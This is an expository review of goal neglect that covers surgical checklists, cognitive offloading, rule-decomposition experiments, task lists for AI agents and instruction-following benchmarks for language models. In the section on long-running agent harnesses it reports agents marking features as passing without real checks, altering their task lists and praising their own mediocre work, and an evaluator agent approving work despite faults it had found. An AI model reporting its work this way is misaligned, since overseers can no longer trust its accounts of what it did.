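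In a Dutch hospital, staff completed the whole list for 39% of operations, and only those patients had a lower risk of death than patients treated before the hospital introduced it. (Urbach and colleagues put the odds ratio at 0.23, while the gynaecology study gives 0.44 for the same research.) Completing the list may not fully explain the lower risk, because a team rushing to save a patient who is bleeding heavily may skip it, and that patient is also more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think that this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference.

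They also point out that the other studies that found large benefits combined the list with team training or used a much longer set of checklists. In a response published by Longwoods, Canadian advocates of the checklist objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions. One of them had helped to introduce the list in every province, so they had experience with the list but also a stake in the result. The hospitals' own compliance figures can't settle the dispute, because a ticked box doesn't show whether staff stopped to check.

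### When people choose to write things down

Surgical teams have to use a list, but in everyday life people decide for themselves whether to make a note. Making a note is an example of what psychologists call intention offloading, which means creating a cue in one's surroundings to trigger an intention later. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on how people decide whether to offload.

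In the basic task, people drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. At the start, they are told to make an exception, such as dragging circle 3 to the top. They can try to remember this or immediately move circle 3 close to the top edge so that its position reminds them. People set more of these reminders when they had three exceptions to remember rather than one, and when sums interrupted the task.

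In a harder version, people forgot about 45% of the exceptions when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders. Some versions also put a price on reminders. Each exception that people remember unaided earns 10 points, and each one they carry out with a reminder earns fewer. Someone with the average error rates would earn 5.5 points per item from memory, so a reminder would be worthwhile only if it paid more than

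5.5 / 0.95 ≈ 5.8 points

People tend to choose reminders even when the payment is below their own break-even point, partly because they underestimate their memory. They also choose reminders because remembering takes effort, which is why paying them for their performance reduces the bias, though it doesn't eliminate it. And they tend to stick with whichever method they had to use earlier. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) had people predict their scores on five practice trials and then told them how they had done. Their later choices were closer to the best strategy. Making predictions without feedback did not help.

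Children under nine knew they would forget more with three exceptions than with one, but they were no more likely to set reminders for the harder trials. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the children understood their own memory but didn't use that knowledge to choose a strategy.

Reminders also seem to reduce differences between people. Ball and colleagues (2022) found that people with higher working memory capacity carried out more intentions unaided, but that this link disappeared when people could set reminders. This resembles the result at Montana State, where stating the goal removed the link between capacity and Stroop errors. However, when almost everyone scores near the maximum, capacity has little variation left to explain. The circle task also requires people to remember several arbitrary instructions, so the reminders may have prevented forgetting rather than neglect.

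In an imaging study described in the same review, setting reminders changed activity in a brain region linked to the content of an intention, but did not reduce activity in another region linked to remembering that there is something to do. This suggests that reminders take over remembering what to do, but not remembering that something needs doing. That fits the experience of surgical teams, who had the rules in writing and still missed the final pause.

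### What happens to unaided memory

Scarampi and Gilbert tested whether relying on reminders weakens memory. They found no such effect in the short term when people who had been using reminders went back to relying on memory, but those people knew they would have to remember for themselves.

In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) tested what happens when a reminder unexpectedly fails to appear. Their 320 students learned pairs of words, such as DUNE and MANOR. During a word-recognition task, they had to press the space bar when they saw DUNE and then type MANOR. In the first session, two groups had the pairs on the screen as reminders and a third group had none. Before the second session, the researchers told one reminder group that the reminders would definitely return and the other that they had a 50% chance of returning. Half the students in each reminder group then saw the reminders again.

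| What students expected in session 2 | Correct with reminders | Correct without reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders for certain | 76% | 15% |
| A 50% chance of reminders | 75% | 21% |
| No reminders | – | 24% and 29% in two groups |

Students who were certain of getting reminders also thought about the word pairs less while they waited. When asked what was on their minds, they mentioned the pairs about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for students who expected no reminders. The researchers regard this as stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy from 29% to 15%, which they call only suggestive.

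In the first session, students with reminders thought about the pairs about as often as students without them. They seem to have stopped keeping the intention in mind only after finding that the reminders worked. The loss is therefore probably limited to the particular intention a person has handed over to a reminder, which would explain why Scarampi and Gilbert found no general loss. It also looks more like forgetting than neglect, since students who expected help may not have learned the pairs well.

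It is also unclear whether people make good use of the attention they free up. Gilbert and colleagues cite experiments in which saving one list of words helped people remember the next. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, however, people who could hand over an intention remembered no more of a video than people who had to keep the intention in mind. They didn't know they would be tested on the video, so they had little reason to use their spare attention to learn it.

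### Agents that rewrite their to-do lists

AI agents also keep written lists, which both record progress and restate the goal. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes Manus, a general-purpose agent that makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task. For complex jobs, Manus writes its plan in a file called todo.md, then rewrites the file as it works, ticking off each finished step.

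Each time the agent rewrites its task list, it puts the unfinished goals at the end of the context window, close to the model's next decision. Ji says this stops the agent from drifting from the task or losing track of earlier goals.

Ji does not report how often Manus completes its tasks with and without the list. Even that comparison would combine two effects, because rewriting the list both repeats the goals and updates the record of progress. A test could separate them by having the agent's software tick off items in a list that stays near the start of the context window. If that worked as well as rewriting, the benefit would come from the record.

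An agent can also fall into a routine. Ji reports that when Manus reviews a batch of 20 CVs, it often starts repeating similar actions because its context window is full of examples of them. Manus counters this by slightly varying the wording and layout of what the model sees. A long checklist of similar items could have the same effect, since each item the model ticks off could make it more likely to tick the next.

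A list does nothing if the agent stops without consulting it, which is why OpenDev's software checks for unfinished items.

### A file of features marked as failing

When a job is too long for one context window, the agent starts a new session with no memory of the last one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts without knowing what the previous shift did. A written file that the next session can read is therefore a remedy for forgetting as well as neglect.

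In Anthropic's November 2025 design, a first agent turns a short request into a file with a long list of testable features. ZenML's *LLMOps database* gives the example of a copy of the claude.ai website, for which the agent listed more than 200 features. Each entry describes a feature and the steps for testing it, and is initially labeled "passes: false". Later sessions work through the file and change the labels as features pass.

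When every feature is initially marked as failing, an item nobody has looked at counts as unfinished, and an agent about to stop early can see how much work remains. But the label is only as reliable as the test behind it. According to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents often marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish. For example, they tested small pieces of code and missed faults that a user would see.

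Agents can also change the list, which a surgical team can't easily do to a printed form. Anthropic stored the features as JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to delete or alter entries there than in ordinary formatted text. AI Engineer (2026) points out that the format doesn't prevent such edits. Software could keep a separate copy and reject any change except to the label.

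### Separating the checker from the worker

In March 2026, Anthropic described a later design that used a separate agent to check the work. The engineer who built it had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. In this design, a planner wrote the specification, a second agent built the software one feature at a time, and an evaluator tested it by clicking through the running program as a user would.

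Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One stage of building a program for making video games had 27 criteria. If the work fell short on any of several measures, the stage failed and the builder received a list of faults.

A separate checker was not enough on its own. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgments seemed reasonable. The multi-agent system still produced a better game than a single agent, whose game didn't respond to the controls, but it cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison covers only one run of each kind, so it can't show how often the extra agents help.

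The engineer then tried to find out which parts of the system mattered. Removing many at once made the results worse without showing why, so the engineer began removing one at a time. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 could work without the division into stages. Removing the planner led to simpler programs with fewer features. The evaluator still helped with work near the limit of what the model could do, but was unnecessary for easier work.

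This is useful evidence about the system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a list. The planner contributes ideas as well as a written specification, the evaluator contributes tests as well as criteria, and the model changed during the work. To test the list directly, researchers could give the same model the same request and tools, with and without the feature file, and count how many of the original requirements it meets over many runs.

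### Better checking and better maintenance

A list can lead to fewer omissions in two ways. It can keep a rule active, so that the person or model follows it in the first place, or it can help them find and correct an omission afterwards. If *m* is the chance of missing an item on the first pass and *c* is the chance that a check leads to its correction, the chance that it remains undone is

*m*(1 − *c*)

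Suppose the caretaker misses each of the ten items on 2% of nights, independently of the others. She then completes all ten on 82% of nights. If a check corrects 80% of her omissions, 0.4% of items remain undone, and all ten are done on 96% of nights. A reminder that cut her initial omissions from 2% to 0.4% would give the same result without a check.

Someone who looked only at the hall in the morning couldn't tell these two effects apart. They would have to record what she had done before the check. The same problem affects the surgical study, which recorded whether patients received antibiotics on time. A team may have remembered the antibiotics unprompted, or discovered at the pause before the first cut that nobody had given them.

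These effects call for different improvements. Checking works best when it doesn't repeat the error it is meant to find. If the caretaker answers from memory and corrects only 20% of her omissions, she leaves the hall in order on about 85% of nights, barely more than with no check. Trying the door helps because it doesn't depend on her memory. Anthropic's evaluator has a similar advantage when it uses the program instead of reading the builder's description of it.

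Anthropic's work on web design roughly separates the effect of written criteria from the effect of checking work against them. Both the builder and the evaluator received the criteria, which included a penalty for generic layouts. The first designs, made before the evaluator gave any feedback, were already noticeably better than designs made without such instructions, so this early gain came from the criteria and not from the checking. Later versions generally improved further, although the engineer sometimes preferred one from the middle of the run. But the builder in the comparison had never received the criteria, so the early gain may have come from new information rather than from following a known rule more reliably.

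Developers can also train a model with a checklist by having another model mark which items each answer satisfies and rewarding answers that satisfy more. The trained model might satisfy more items in its first draft, or it might get better at finding and fixing missed items before it answers. Counting the missed items in both the first draft and the final answer would show which had improved.

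## Splitting a task into parts for people

Decomposition divides the rules of a task among its parts, whereas a checklist keeps them all in one place. If people neglect a rule because they have too many others to follow, decomposition should help more than repeating the rule would. But the best way to split the task depends on whether having too many rules in the whole task, in one part of it or at one moment causes the neglect.

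### Extra rules that nobody used

In 2008, John Duncan and colleagues showed people pairs of digits, usually with a coloured shape around each digit. If the shapes matched in colour or outline, but not both, the person pressed a key on the side of the larger digit. If the shapes matched in both ways or in neither, the person did nothing.

One group learned only these rules. A second group also learned and practised adding up digits that had no shapes around them and saying the total. The researchers then told this group that no bare digits would appear in the test, and none did, so both groups did the same task. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) reports that the group with the extra instructions was much more likely to neglect a rule. A common error was to press a key when the shapes matched in both ways, and to keep doing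 so throughout the test. People who did this could often state the correct rule afterwards, and they tended to have low fluid intelligence.

The extra rule can't have overloaded people while they were responding, because each moment of the test made the same demands on both groups. Duncan and colleagues concluded that the damage occurred while people listened to the instructions, when the extra rule competed with the others for limited space in their task model. The model also seems to last, since people still kept the addition rule in it after they knew they wouldn't need it.

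However, the second group had practised adding as well as hearing about it. They may have got into the habit of responding to every pair of digits, which would explain why they pressed a key in the test when they should have done nothing.

Another experiment in the 2008 study came closer to testing decomposition as a remedy. People did one block of trials with letters and another with numbers, each with its own rules. *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed* (Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues, 2017) reports that people ignored a cue to switch sides more often when they received both sets of rules at the start than when they received each set just before its block. But rules given just before a block are also fresher, so the benefit may have come partly from timing.

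### Vehicles and books

If the total number of rules causes neglect, an extra rule should do the same harm wherever it falls in the task. Bhandari and Duncan tested this with tasks that had two separate halves. In one of them, some screens showed vehicles and others showed books, in random order:

| Decision | Vehicles | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Which side of the screen? | Minus sign means left, plus means right | 1 means left, 2 means right |
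| Which picture? | The motorbike, not the car | The open book |
| Which item below it? | The lower-case letter | The horizontal bar |
| What response? | Touch the letter, but if there is a dot below it, touch the dot | Touch the bar, but if there is a T below it, touch both bars, the horizontal one first |

Suppose a plus sign appears, so the person looks to the right and finds the motorbike. Below it are the letters *g* and *R*, with a dot below the *g*. The person should touch the dot. Someone who neglects the exception touches the *g*, which is the right response on three-quarters of the trials.

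Each half could also take a simple form, in which the screen showed a single motorbike or book, so only the last two of the four decisions remained. The researchers could therefore add rules to the vehicles while leaving the books simple, or the reverse.

In Experiment 1, 32 adults aged 40 to 67 did four tasks of this kind, each with different pictures. Both halves were simple in one task, both were complex in another, and only one half was complex in the other two. People had up to 20 seconds to respond. Before each task they answered questions about every rule, and the researchers corrected them until they got everything right.

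People hardly ever chose the wrong side or picture. Their errors were in the response, mostly on trials where the exception applied, and people with low fluid intelligence made more of them (test score and accuracy correlated at .57). Errors on a half's exception were more common when that half had the additional rules, but additional rules in the other half made no reliable difference.

Experiment 2 gave the same result with 48 more people. When the researchers pooled the two experiments, they could compare tasks with the same total number of rules, in which one half was simple and the other complex:

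| Where the additional rules were | Correct when the exception applied | Correct on ordinary trials | Share of cases with gross failure on the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the other half | 92.4% | 95.1% | 3% |
| In the same half | 82.8% | 91.7% | 12% |

A gross failure means getting no more than half of the relevant trials right. Errors on the exception more than doubled when the additional rules were in the same half, although people had just as much to learn. The difference on ordinary trials was smaller and not reliable. The pooled data also showed a small effect there of rules in the other half, so the two halves were not completely independent.

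Bhandari and Duncan therefore revised the earlier explanation. They argue that a person has to divide a task into what they call attentional episodes, each of which brings up only the rules for the current decision. Vehicles and books are easy to keep apart because they look different and have separate rules. The choice of picture is harder to separate from the response to it, because the response always follows the choice. Someone deciding whether to touch the letter or the dot no longer needs the rule about motorbikes, but may be unable to put it aside.

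This raises a puzzle about the 2008 experiment, because bare digits were also a separate kind of trial and the rule for them still hurt performance. One explanation is that both kinds of trial used digits, whereas vehicles and books share almost nothing. Another is that everyone in the later experiments had to learn two halves. Bhandari and Duncan varied how complicated the other half was but never removed it, so its presence alone may still have caused some neglect. Testing a group that learned only the vehicles would have shown whether it did.

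### Simplifying the screen afterwards

Some trials tested whether people do better when the task becomes easier in the middle. In half of the blocks, a complex half of the task sometimes appeared in its simple form, with one picture and no choice. The researchers had told people this would happen.

Making the trials easier helped very little. When the exception applied, people were right on 84.0% of the easier trials and 81.4% of the full ones in Experiment 1, and on 81.5% and 79.7% in Experiment 2. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, and the researchers conclude that the errors came from the rules people had learned rather than the demands of each trial. A rough calculation combining the two experiments gives a benefit of about two percentage points, which is barely significant. The screen may therefore have had a small effect, but moving the rules from one half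 of the task to the other made a difference of almost ten points.

Hiding the irrelevant pictures splits the task on the screen, but the person has already learned it as a whole.

### Had people forgotten the exception?

At the end of each task, the researchers asked participants about the rules again. A misremembered rule could explain 17 of the 49 gross failures in Experiment 1, counting exceptions and ordinary trials together, and 36 of the 76 in Experiment 2. So most of the failures looked like neglect, though only just over half did in Experiment 2. The researchers excluded cases of faulty recall from the accuracy analysis, so forgetting can't explain the effect of the additional rules.

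Wrong and correct answers are both hard to interpret. Someone who has followed the wrong rule for 160 trials may come to remember it as the right one, in which case the neglect caused the forgetting. One question was what to do on seeing a dot below the lower-case letter. Because the question mentions the dot, a correct answer doesn't show that the person would have thought of the exception without a prompt.

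The errors also varied. Of the 78 gross failures on exceptions, only 17 involved ignoring the exception altogether, as people do in the letter-monitoring task. In 25, people gave a response that belonged to the other half or to an earlier task, such as touching twice when they should have touched the dot. In another 20, all in Experiment 2, they confused the mark for an exception with the mark for an ordinary trial. Many of these people were evidently trying to follow an exception but had mixed up its details. Bhandari and Duncan count all of these errors as neglect because people failed to use rules that they could usually recall. But a reminder that an exception exists would help only those who had ignored it, because the others needed to keep similar rules apart.

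### Rearranging the instructions

The simplest way to split a task would be to explain it in parts. In Experiment 2, Bhandari and Duncan gave half of the participants all the rules for vehicles and then all the rules for books. The other half heard the rules for both together, first how to choose a picture, then which item to look at, and finally how to respond. If the order of the instructions determines how people divide a task, the second group should have found it harder to keep vehicles and books separate.

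The two groups performed about equally well, and adding rules hurt both by the same amount. When asked to repeat the mixed instructions, people often regrouped them by vehicles and books without being told to. They seem to have inferred this structure from the task itself.

With only 24 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations, but could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both versions were also fairly well organised, with numbered steps and printed examples that showed vehicles and books separately. But people who heard the rules grouped by subject still neglected the exception when its half of the task was complex, so grouping the rules this way does not eliminate neglect.

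Changing the materials may do more. Bhandari and Duncan cite work by Diamond, Carlson and Beck (2005) on the card game in which children switch sorting rules. Separating the two sorting features in space made children less likely to keep using the old rule. Bhandari and Duncan also cite evidence that people with frontal lobe damage remember a list better when someone else groups it into categories. In both cases, the experimenter divided up the material that people saw or heard.

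### How neglect sets in

Bhandari and Duncan looked at how each gross failure developed. On the first trials where the exception applied, people gave the correct response about 40% of the time and the wrong response they later settled on about as often. Over roughly ten such trials, correct responses fell almost to zero, the wrong response took over, and people became faster. This pattern differs from what Duncan and colleagues had assumed in 2008, which was that people lose a rule while they are listening to the instructions.

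This suggests that they tried out different responses while searching for the right rule and then practised a wrong one until it became routine, rather than missing the exception from the start. The extra rules would make the right one harder to find during this search. Biondo's finding that early neglect looks like a faulty task model fits this account.

Exceptions were rare, so the early trials covered more of the task than they might seem to. Each half of a task had one exception in the practice block and two in every later block, so it took nearly half the task to reach ten. The analysis covers only people who failed. Those who succeeded may have begun with the same uncertainty and then settled on the right response, and comparing the two groups might show why some succeeded and others failed.

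If neglect does set in this way, the best time for a remedy is early. Someone could first learn to respond to a single motorbike, and start choosing between pictures only after getting several exceptions right. Bhandari and Duncan didn't try this, and their practice blocks contained the full set of rules from the start.

### Puzzles laid out in parts

Duncan and three colleagues then asked whether the same difficulty explains why some people do badly on tests of fluid intelligence. In a matrix puzzle, several shapes change at once, and the person has to work out each change separately. *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (2017) proposes that the critical ability is splitting a complex whole into simple parts and attending to each in turn.

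To test this, the researchers made puzzles that are trivial once someone has split them. Suppose each picture has three shapes joined to a small circle. From the first picture to the second, the left shape stays the same, the top one turns upside down, and the right one changes from white to black. The person has to make the same changes to a third picture. They draw the answer instead of choosing from a set of options, so they can finish one shape before thinking about the next, which reduces the demands on memory. One experiment also had no time limit.

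Adults with low fluid intelligence still did badly. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports that their errors largely vanished when the researchers laid the puzzle out as three small puzzles, each with one shape. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2017) reports that scores on the new test correlated strongly with scores on a traditional one. The Unit takes this as evidence that traditional tests mainly measure the ability to split a problem into parts.

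O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 children aged six to ten. Each child did ten puzzles of each kind, and the researchers scored each shape separately:

| Layout | Shapes correct | Average time before starting to draw |
|---|---|---|
| All three shapes together | 56% | 11.5 seconds |
| Each shape in its own puzzle | 89% | 6.8 seconds |

Splitting the puzzles removed three-quarters of the errors. The most common error was drawing a version of the shape that appeared elsewhere in the puzzle, such as a white triangle when the answer was a black one. These errors fell from 7.8 to 1.7 per child, out of 30 shapes.

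Unlike adults with low fluid intelligence, children with low fluid intelligence gained no more than their peers. This is surprising because many children scored close to the maximum on the split puzzles. The most able children therefore had the least room to improve, which by itself should have made the gains of the least able look larger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that children of this age may all resemble adults with low fluid intelligence, in that few of them split a puzzle on their own. Adults with high fluid intelligence may split puzzles without help and therefore gain little from the new layout.

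These experiments measure problem solving rather than neglect, because the children had to discover rules such as "turn the top shape upside down" for themselves. The researchers didn't ask them to state the rules afterwards. The closest thing to a rule that the children were given was an instruction about method. Before the test, the researchers worked through examples with each child one shape at a time, then told the child to solve the harder puzzles the same way. A child who understood this and still tried to draw everything at once was arguably neglecting an instruction, but the study can't show how many did.

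The split layout may also help because it shows that there are three things to draw, and children left out fewer shapes when they used it. The researchers acknowledge that it may also place less demand on memory.

Children who did the ten split puzzles first were no better at the ten ordinary ones than children who did the ordinary ones first, so working on puzzles that someone else had split did not teach them to split puzzles themselves. A teacher who divides up every assignment may therefore get better work without making pupils any better at dividing up assignments.

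After a task is split, a person may also have to put the parts back together. The researchers deliberately removed this difficulty by using answers whose three shapes don't affect one another. A later review co-written by Duncan, *Integrated Intelligence from Distributed Brain Activity*, describes fluid intelligence as a process of focus and integration. Decomposition supplies the focus, but a person planning a journey still has to integrate the parts by checking that the train arrives before the ferry leaves.

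### What happens in the brain

Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, scanned people's brains while they followed rules from a smaller or larger set. Before each run, participants memorised two or four pairs, each a geometric figure and a picture. When one of the figures appeared, they watched a stream of pictures for 29 seconds and pressed a key whenever they saw the picture paired with it. They had to ignore lures, which were pictures paired with other figures.

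Only one rule applied at a time. In the runs with four rules, two came up only in short periods that the researchers left out of the main analysis. The rest of the run was the same as a run with two rules, so any difference must have come from the other two rules people had in mind.

Of the 36 people analysed, those who scored in the lower half on a fluid intelligence test missed more targets with four rules than with two. They could all state every rule before and after each run. The multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task, responded less to targets and lures with four rules, especially in the lower-scoring group. Its response to the figures that announced each rule and to irrelevant pictures showed no such difference.

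The weaker response fits the idea that a larger set of rules makes it harder to focus on the current one. Extra effort on a harder task might be expected to increase activity instead. The weaker response can't be a side effect of errors, because the analysis included only trials with correct responses.

However, the errors were much milder than those in the vehicles task. People missed or wrongly responded to only 1% to 4% of the pictures, so the scans may reflect slight lapses more than persistent neglect. The scans also don't show whether the weaker response causes errors or only accompanies them. To test decomposition, researchers could teach people two rules, scan them, and then teach them the other two. If splitting relieves the limit that Tschentscher and colleagues describe, the response should stay strong throughout.

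### Is speed the real limit?

Iveson and colleagues suspected that neglect depends on how quickly people can put a rule into effect. In the letter-monitoring task, more letters follow the plus or minus sign almost immediately. A slow person may know the rule and see the sign, but still be starting to apply the rule when the letters arrive. Slower people also tend to have lower fluid intelligence, so earlier studies could have confused the effects of the two.

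The researchers gave the task to 151 younger and 92 older adults in three experiments. Some learned the usual three rules and others learned one or two more, such as to ignore lower-case letters. The additional rules did not increase neglect in either age group. Among older adults, slow reaction times predicted neglect, and fluid intelligence did not improve the prediction once the researchers had accounted for speed. But among younger adults, fluid intelligence predicted neglect weakly and speed did not predict it.

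A fourth experiment shortened the gap between letters from 200 to 160 milliseconds. Older adults neglected the sign more often at the faster pace, while younger adults did not. But the researchers compared a new group at the faster pace with people from their first experiment, and the older adults in the new group were nearly six years older on average. Age had predicted neglect in the earlier experiments, so the faster pace may not explain the whole difference. The researchers had also expected the faster pace to affect slower people more than quick ones, but it did not.

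Speed can't be the whole explanation, because people neglected rules in the vehicles task even when they had 20 seconds to respond. It may still matter in fast tasks, and if it does, the remedy would be more time or an earlier signal instead of fewer rules.

The finding about additional rules is a bigger challenge to Bhandari and Duncan's account. A rule about lower-case letters belongs to the same part of the task as the rule about the sign, so it should have caused more neglect. The younger adults may have been too able to show the effect, since their average IQ was 120 and gross failures are rare above 100. That explanation doesn't work for the older adults, whose average was 97. Iveson and colleagues suggest that the number of rules matters less than how much they compete. Ignoring lower-case letters doesn't conflict with switching sides, whereas the letter and number rules in the 2008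 study were similar enough to get mixed up. If they are right, splitting a task helps mainly when it separates rules that people could confuse.

### The role of conflict

Competition between responses could also explain the link with fluid intelligence. Carroll and Bright (2016), in *Involvement of Spearman's g in conceptualisation versus execution of complex tasks*, ran four experiments that varied a task's complexity and whether it made two responses compete, as the Stroop test does. When responses conflicted, performance depended more on fluid intelligence, even in a simpler task. Without conflict, fluid intelligence mattered only when the task was very complex. How well people had understood and organised the instructions beforehand also mattered, but only when they had to hold back a strong response.

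The exception in the vehicles task involves this kind of conflict, because touching the letter is right three times out of four. But conflict alone can't explain the results. The tendency to touch the letter is the same whether or not the person first has to choose a motorbike, yet neglect increased when that choice was part of the task. The two causes may work together, with additional rules weakening the exception so that the person follows habit instead. As this would predict, additional rules affected exceptions more than ordinary trials.

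Another remedy would be to remove the conflict instead of splitting the task. For example, the researchers could have made exceptions as common as ordinary trials, so that touching the letter never became a habit. If that eliminated neglect with the same number of rules, this kind of task would not need to be split.

### Teaching people to split tasks themselves

In all these experiments, the researchers decided where to divide the task, but outside the laboratory people usually have to divide tasks themselves. Goal Management Training, a rehabilitation programme used with people who have brain injuries, teaches them to stop, state their goal and split it into smaller steps. Someone hosting a family lunch might pause, say "lunch for six at one o'clock", and then deal separately with shopping, cooking and setting the table.

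The programme combines three remedies. Patients first stop, which interrupts whatever they are absorbed in, much as a content-free cue does. They then restate the goal and finally split it into parts. If they improve, the cause could be any of these steps or the attention they receive from a therapist. Each step also makes the next one possible, since people can't split a goal that they haven't stopped to consider. Removing one step may therefore weaken the others, so the benefit of the whole programme may not equal the sum of the benefits of each step used alone.

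The trial of "STOP" texts by Gracey and colleagues included a shortened form of the training, but a benefit was detectable only while the texts were arriving. The prompt to stop may have produced most of the benefit, or people may have learned to split their goals but done so only when reminded.

To isolate the effect of splitting, researchers could teach two groups of patients to stop and state their goal, and teach only one group to divide it into steps. The other group would spend that time on a plausible but unrelated activity, so that both had the same number of sessions. Both groups would also get the same prompts afterwards. Some test tasks should be simple enough to need no splitting. If splitting is what helps, the groups should differ on the complicated tasks and perform equally well on the simple ones.

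## Splitting a task into parts for language models

Bhandari and Duncan found that extra rules did less harm when they belonged to a separate half of the task, but people had to keep the halves apart mentally. A developer can separate the parts of a language model's task in software by leaving a rule out of the context window until the model needs it, though much of what developers call decomposition doesn't do this.

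### Three meanings of decomposition

Suppose a model has to write a leaflet for a cookery class. The leaflet needs a recipe in metric units, a shopping list in alphabetical order and a warning that names each allergen in capitals. A developer could split the work in any of these ways:

| Method | What the model sees when it writes the shopping list |
|---|---|
| Steps within one context | All the rules, the recipe and any notes the model has made |
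| Separate calls | The recipe and the rule about alphabetical order |
| Sub-agents | Whatever the main agent passes on, plus the sub-agent's own standing instructions |

Asking a model to work in steps within one context only sets the order of the work. The rules about units and allergens stay in the context and can still interfere with the rule about alphabetical order. With separate calls, the developer can leave those rules out, if they know which rules each part needs. A sub-agent starts without the main agent's history, but it may still receive every rule if the main agent copies them all into its request.

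Some methods give the model a smaller question at each step but a longer history to read. In least-to-most prompting, introduced in 2022, a model lists simpler sub-problems and solves them in order, and each new prompt includes the earlier answers.

In the coding agent OpenDev, Bui builds sub-agents from the same code as the main agent. Each has its own system prompt and a restricted set of tools, and starts with a blank message history every time. Withholding a tool is stricter than telling the model not to use it, because the model never receives the tool's description. A blank history likewise keeps out earlier distractions, but it also removes useful facts.

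### How small failure rates multiply

A model can break at least one rule in most of its answers without neglecting any particular rule very often. If it keeps each rule with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance that it keeps all *n* rules is

*pⁿ*

| Chance of keeping each rule | All of ten rules | All of fifty rules |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
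| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model that follows each of fifty rules 98% of the time breaks at least one in nearly two-thirds of its answers, even though it follows each rule as reliably as it did with ten. If the extra rules caused neglect, the model would also follow each rule less often.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured both rates. Their ManyIFEval test combines 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, with one to ten compatible rules, such as "use exactly two bullet points". A program checks each rule. The fourth column below raises the rate in the third column to the tenth power:

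| Model | A rule on its own | Each of ten rules | All ten, if independent | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |

The simple formula predicts the results well. For o3-mini, rounding could explain the whole difference between the predicted and observed rates, because a true per-rule rate of 97.5% would give 78% for all ten rules. The formula is also too optimistic because rules differ in difficulty. If a model always keeps nine rules and keeps the tenth half the time, its average is 95%, so the formula predicts that it will keep all ten 60% of the time, but the actual rate is 50%.

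The formula fails when it uses success rates from rules tested on their own. GPT-4o's rate of 94% would predict 54% for all ten rules, far above the measured 21%. Across six models, these predictions were wrong by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for predictions that used each rule's success rate when given with nine others. For GPT-4o, then, accumulation accounts for the fall from 94% to 54%. The further fall to 21% occurs because the model follows each rule less reliably when given all ten, and only this part looks like neglect.

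Even a steep fall in how often a model follows one rule may have a more specific cause. In a second test, Harada and colleagues asked for short Python programs with up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when it was given all six.

One of the other rules was to include the MIT licence notice, a standard legal text with long sentences. A model that pastes the notice without breaking up its lines will exceed the limit. Claude's scores fit a clash of this kind better than a general overload. If one particular pair of rules always clashed, and every pair came up equally often, the clash alone would limit success to the figures in the second row:

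| | Two rules | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude kept all the rules | 84% | 67% | 48% | 29% | 1% |
| Most it could score with one clashing pair | 93% | 80% | 60% | 33% | 0% |

A model can add the licence and still obey the line-length rule, since GPT-4o kept all six rules 68% of the time. But a developer who split these two instructions between separate calls would probably make things worse, because the call that adds the licence needs the line-length rule.

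### From ten rules to five thousand

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested models with many more instructions. In its IFScale test, a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 particular words, and the score is the share of those words that appear. The score fell for all 20 models as the number of words grew, so the models became less likely to follow any given instruction. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

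Performance declined differently across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which both reason before answering, were nearly perfect up to at least 150 words and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start. GPT-4o and several smaller models dropped quickly and then levelled off at a low score. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalysed 5,993 of the reports, from 24 model configurations, and estimated compliance with 500 rules at between 7% and 69%, or about 34 to 345 words.

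These failures are closer to neglect than most benchmark errors are, because including a given word is easy and models usually omitted the missing words entirely. With 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout omitted a word about 35 times as often as it used a near variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". But some reports were too short. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly one word in three would have had to come from the list.

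A rule's position also complicates the comparison. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) notes that longer lists also put some rules further down, and that earlier studies did not separate the effects of length and position. In IFScale, models missed more words from the last third of the list than from the first, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words. A developer could address position by moving an important rule to the top, without splitting the task.

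In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, reran the original test on newer models with a larger vocabulary. According to its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, current models included all 500 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. At 5,000, Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half, while GPT-5.5 still included 99%, though that left about 50 words missing from each report.

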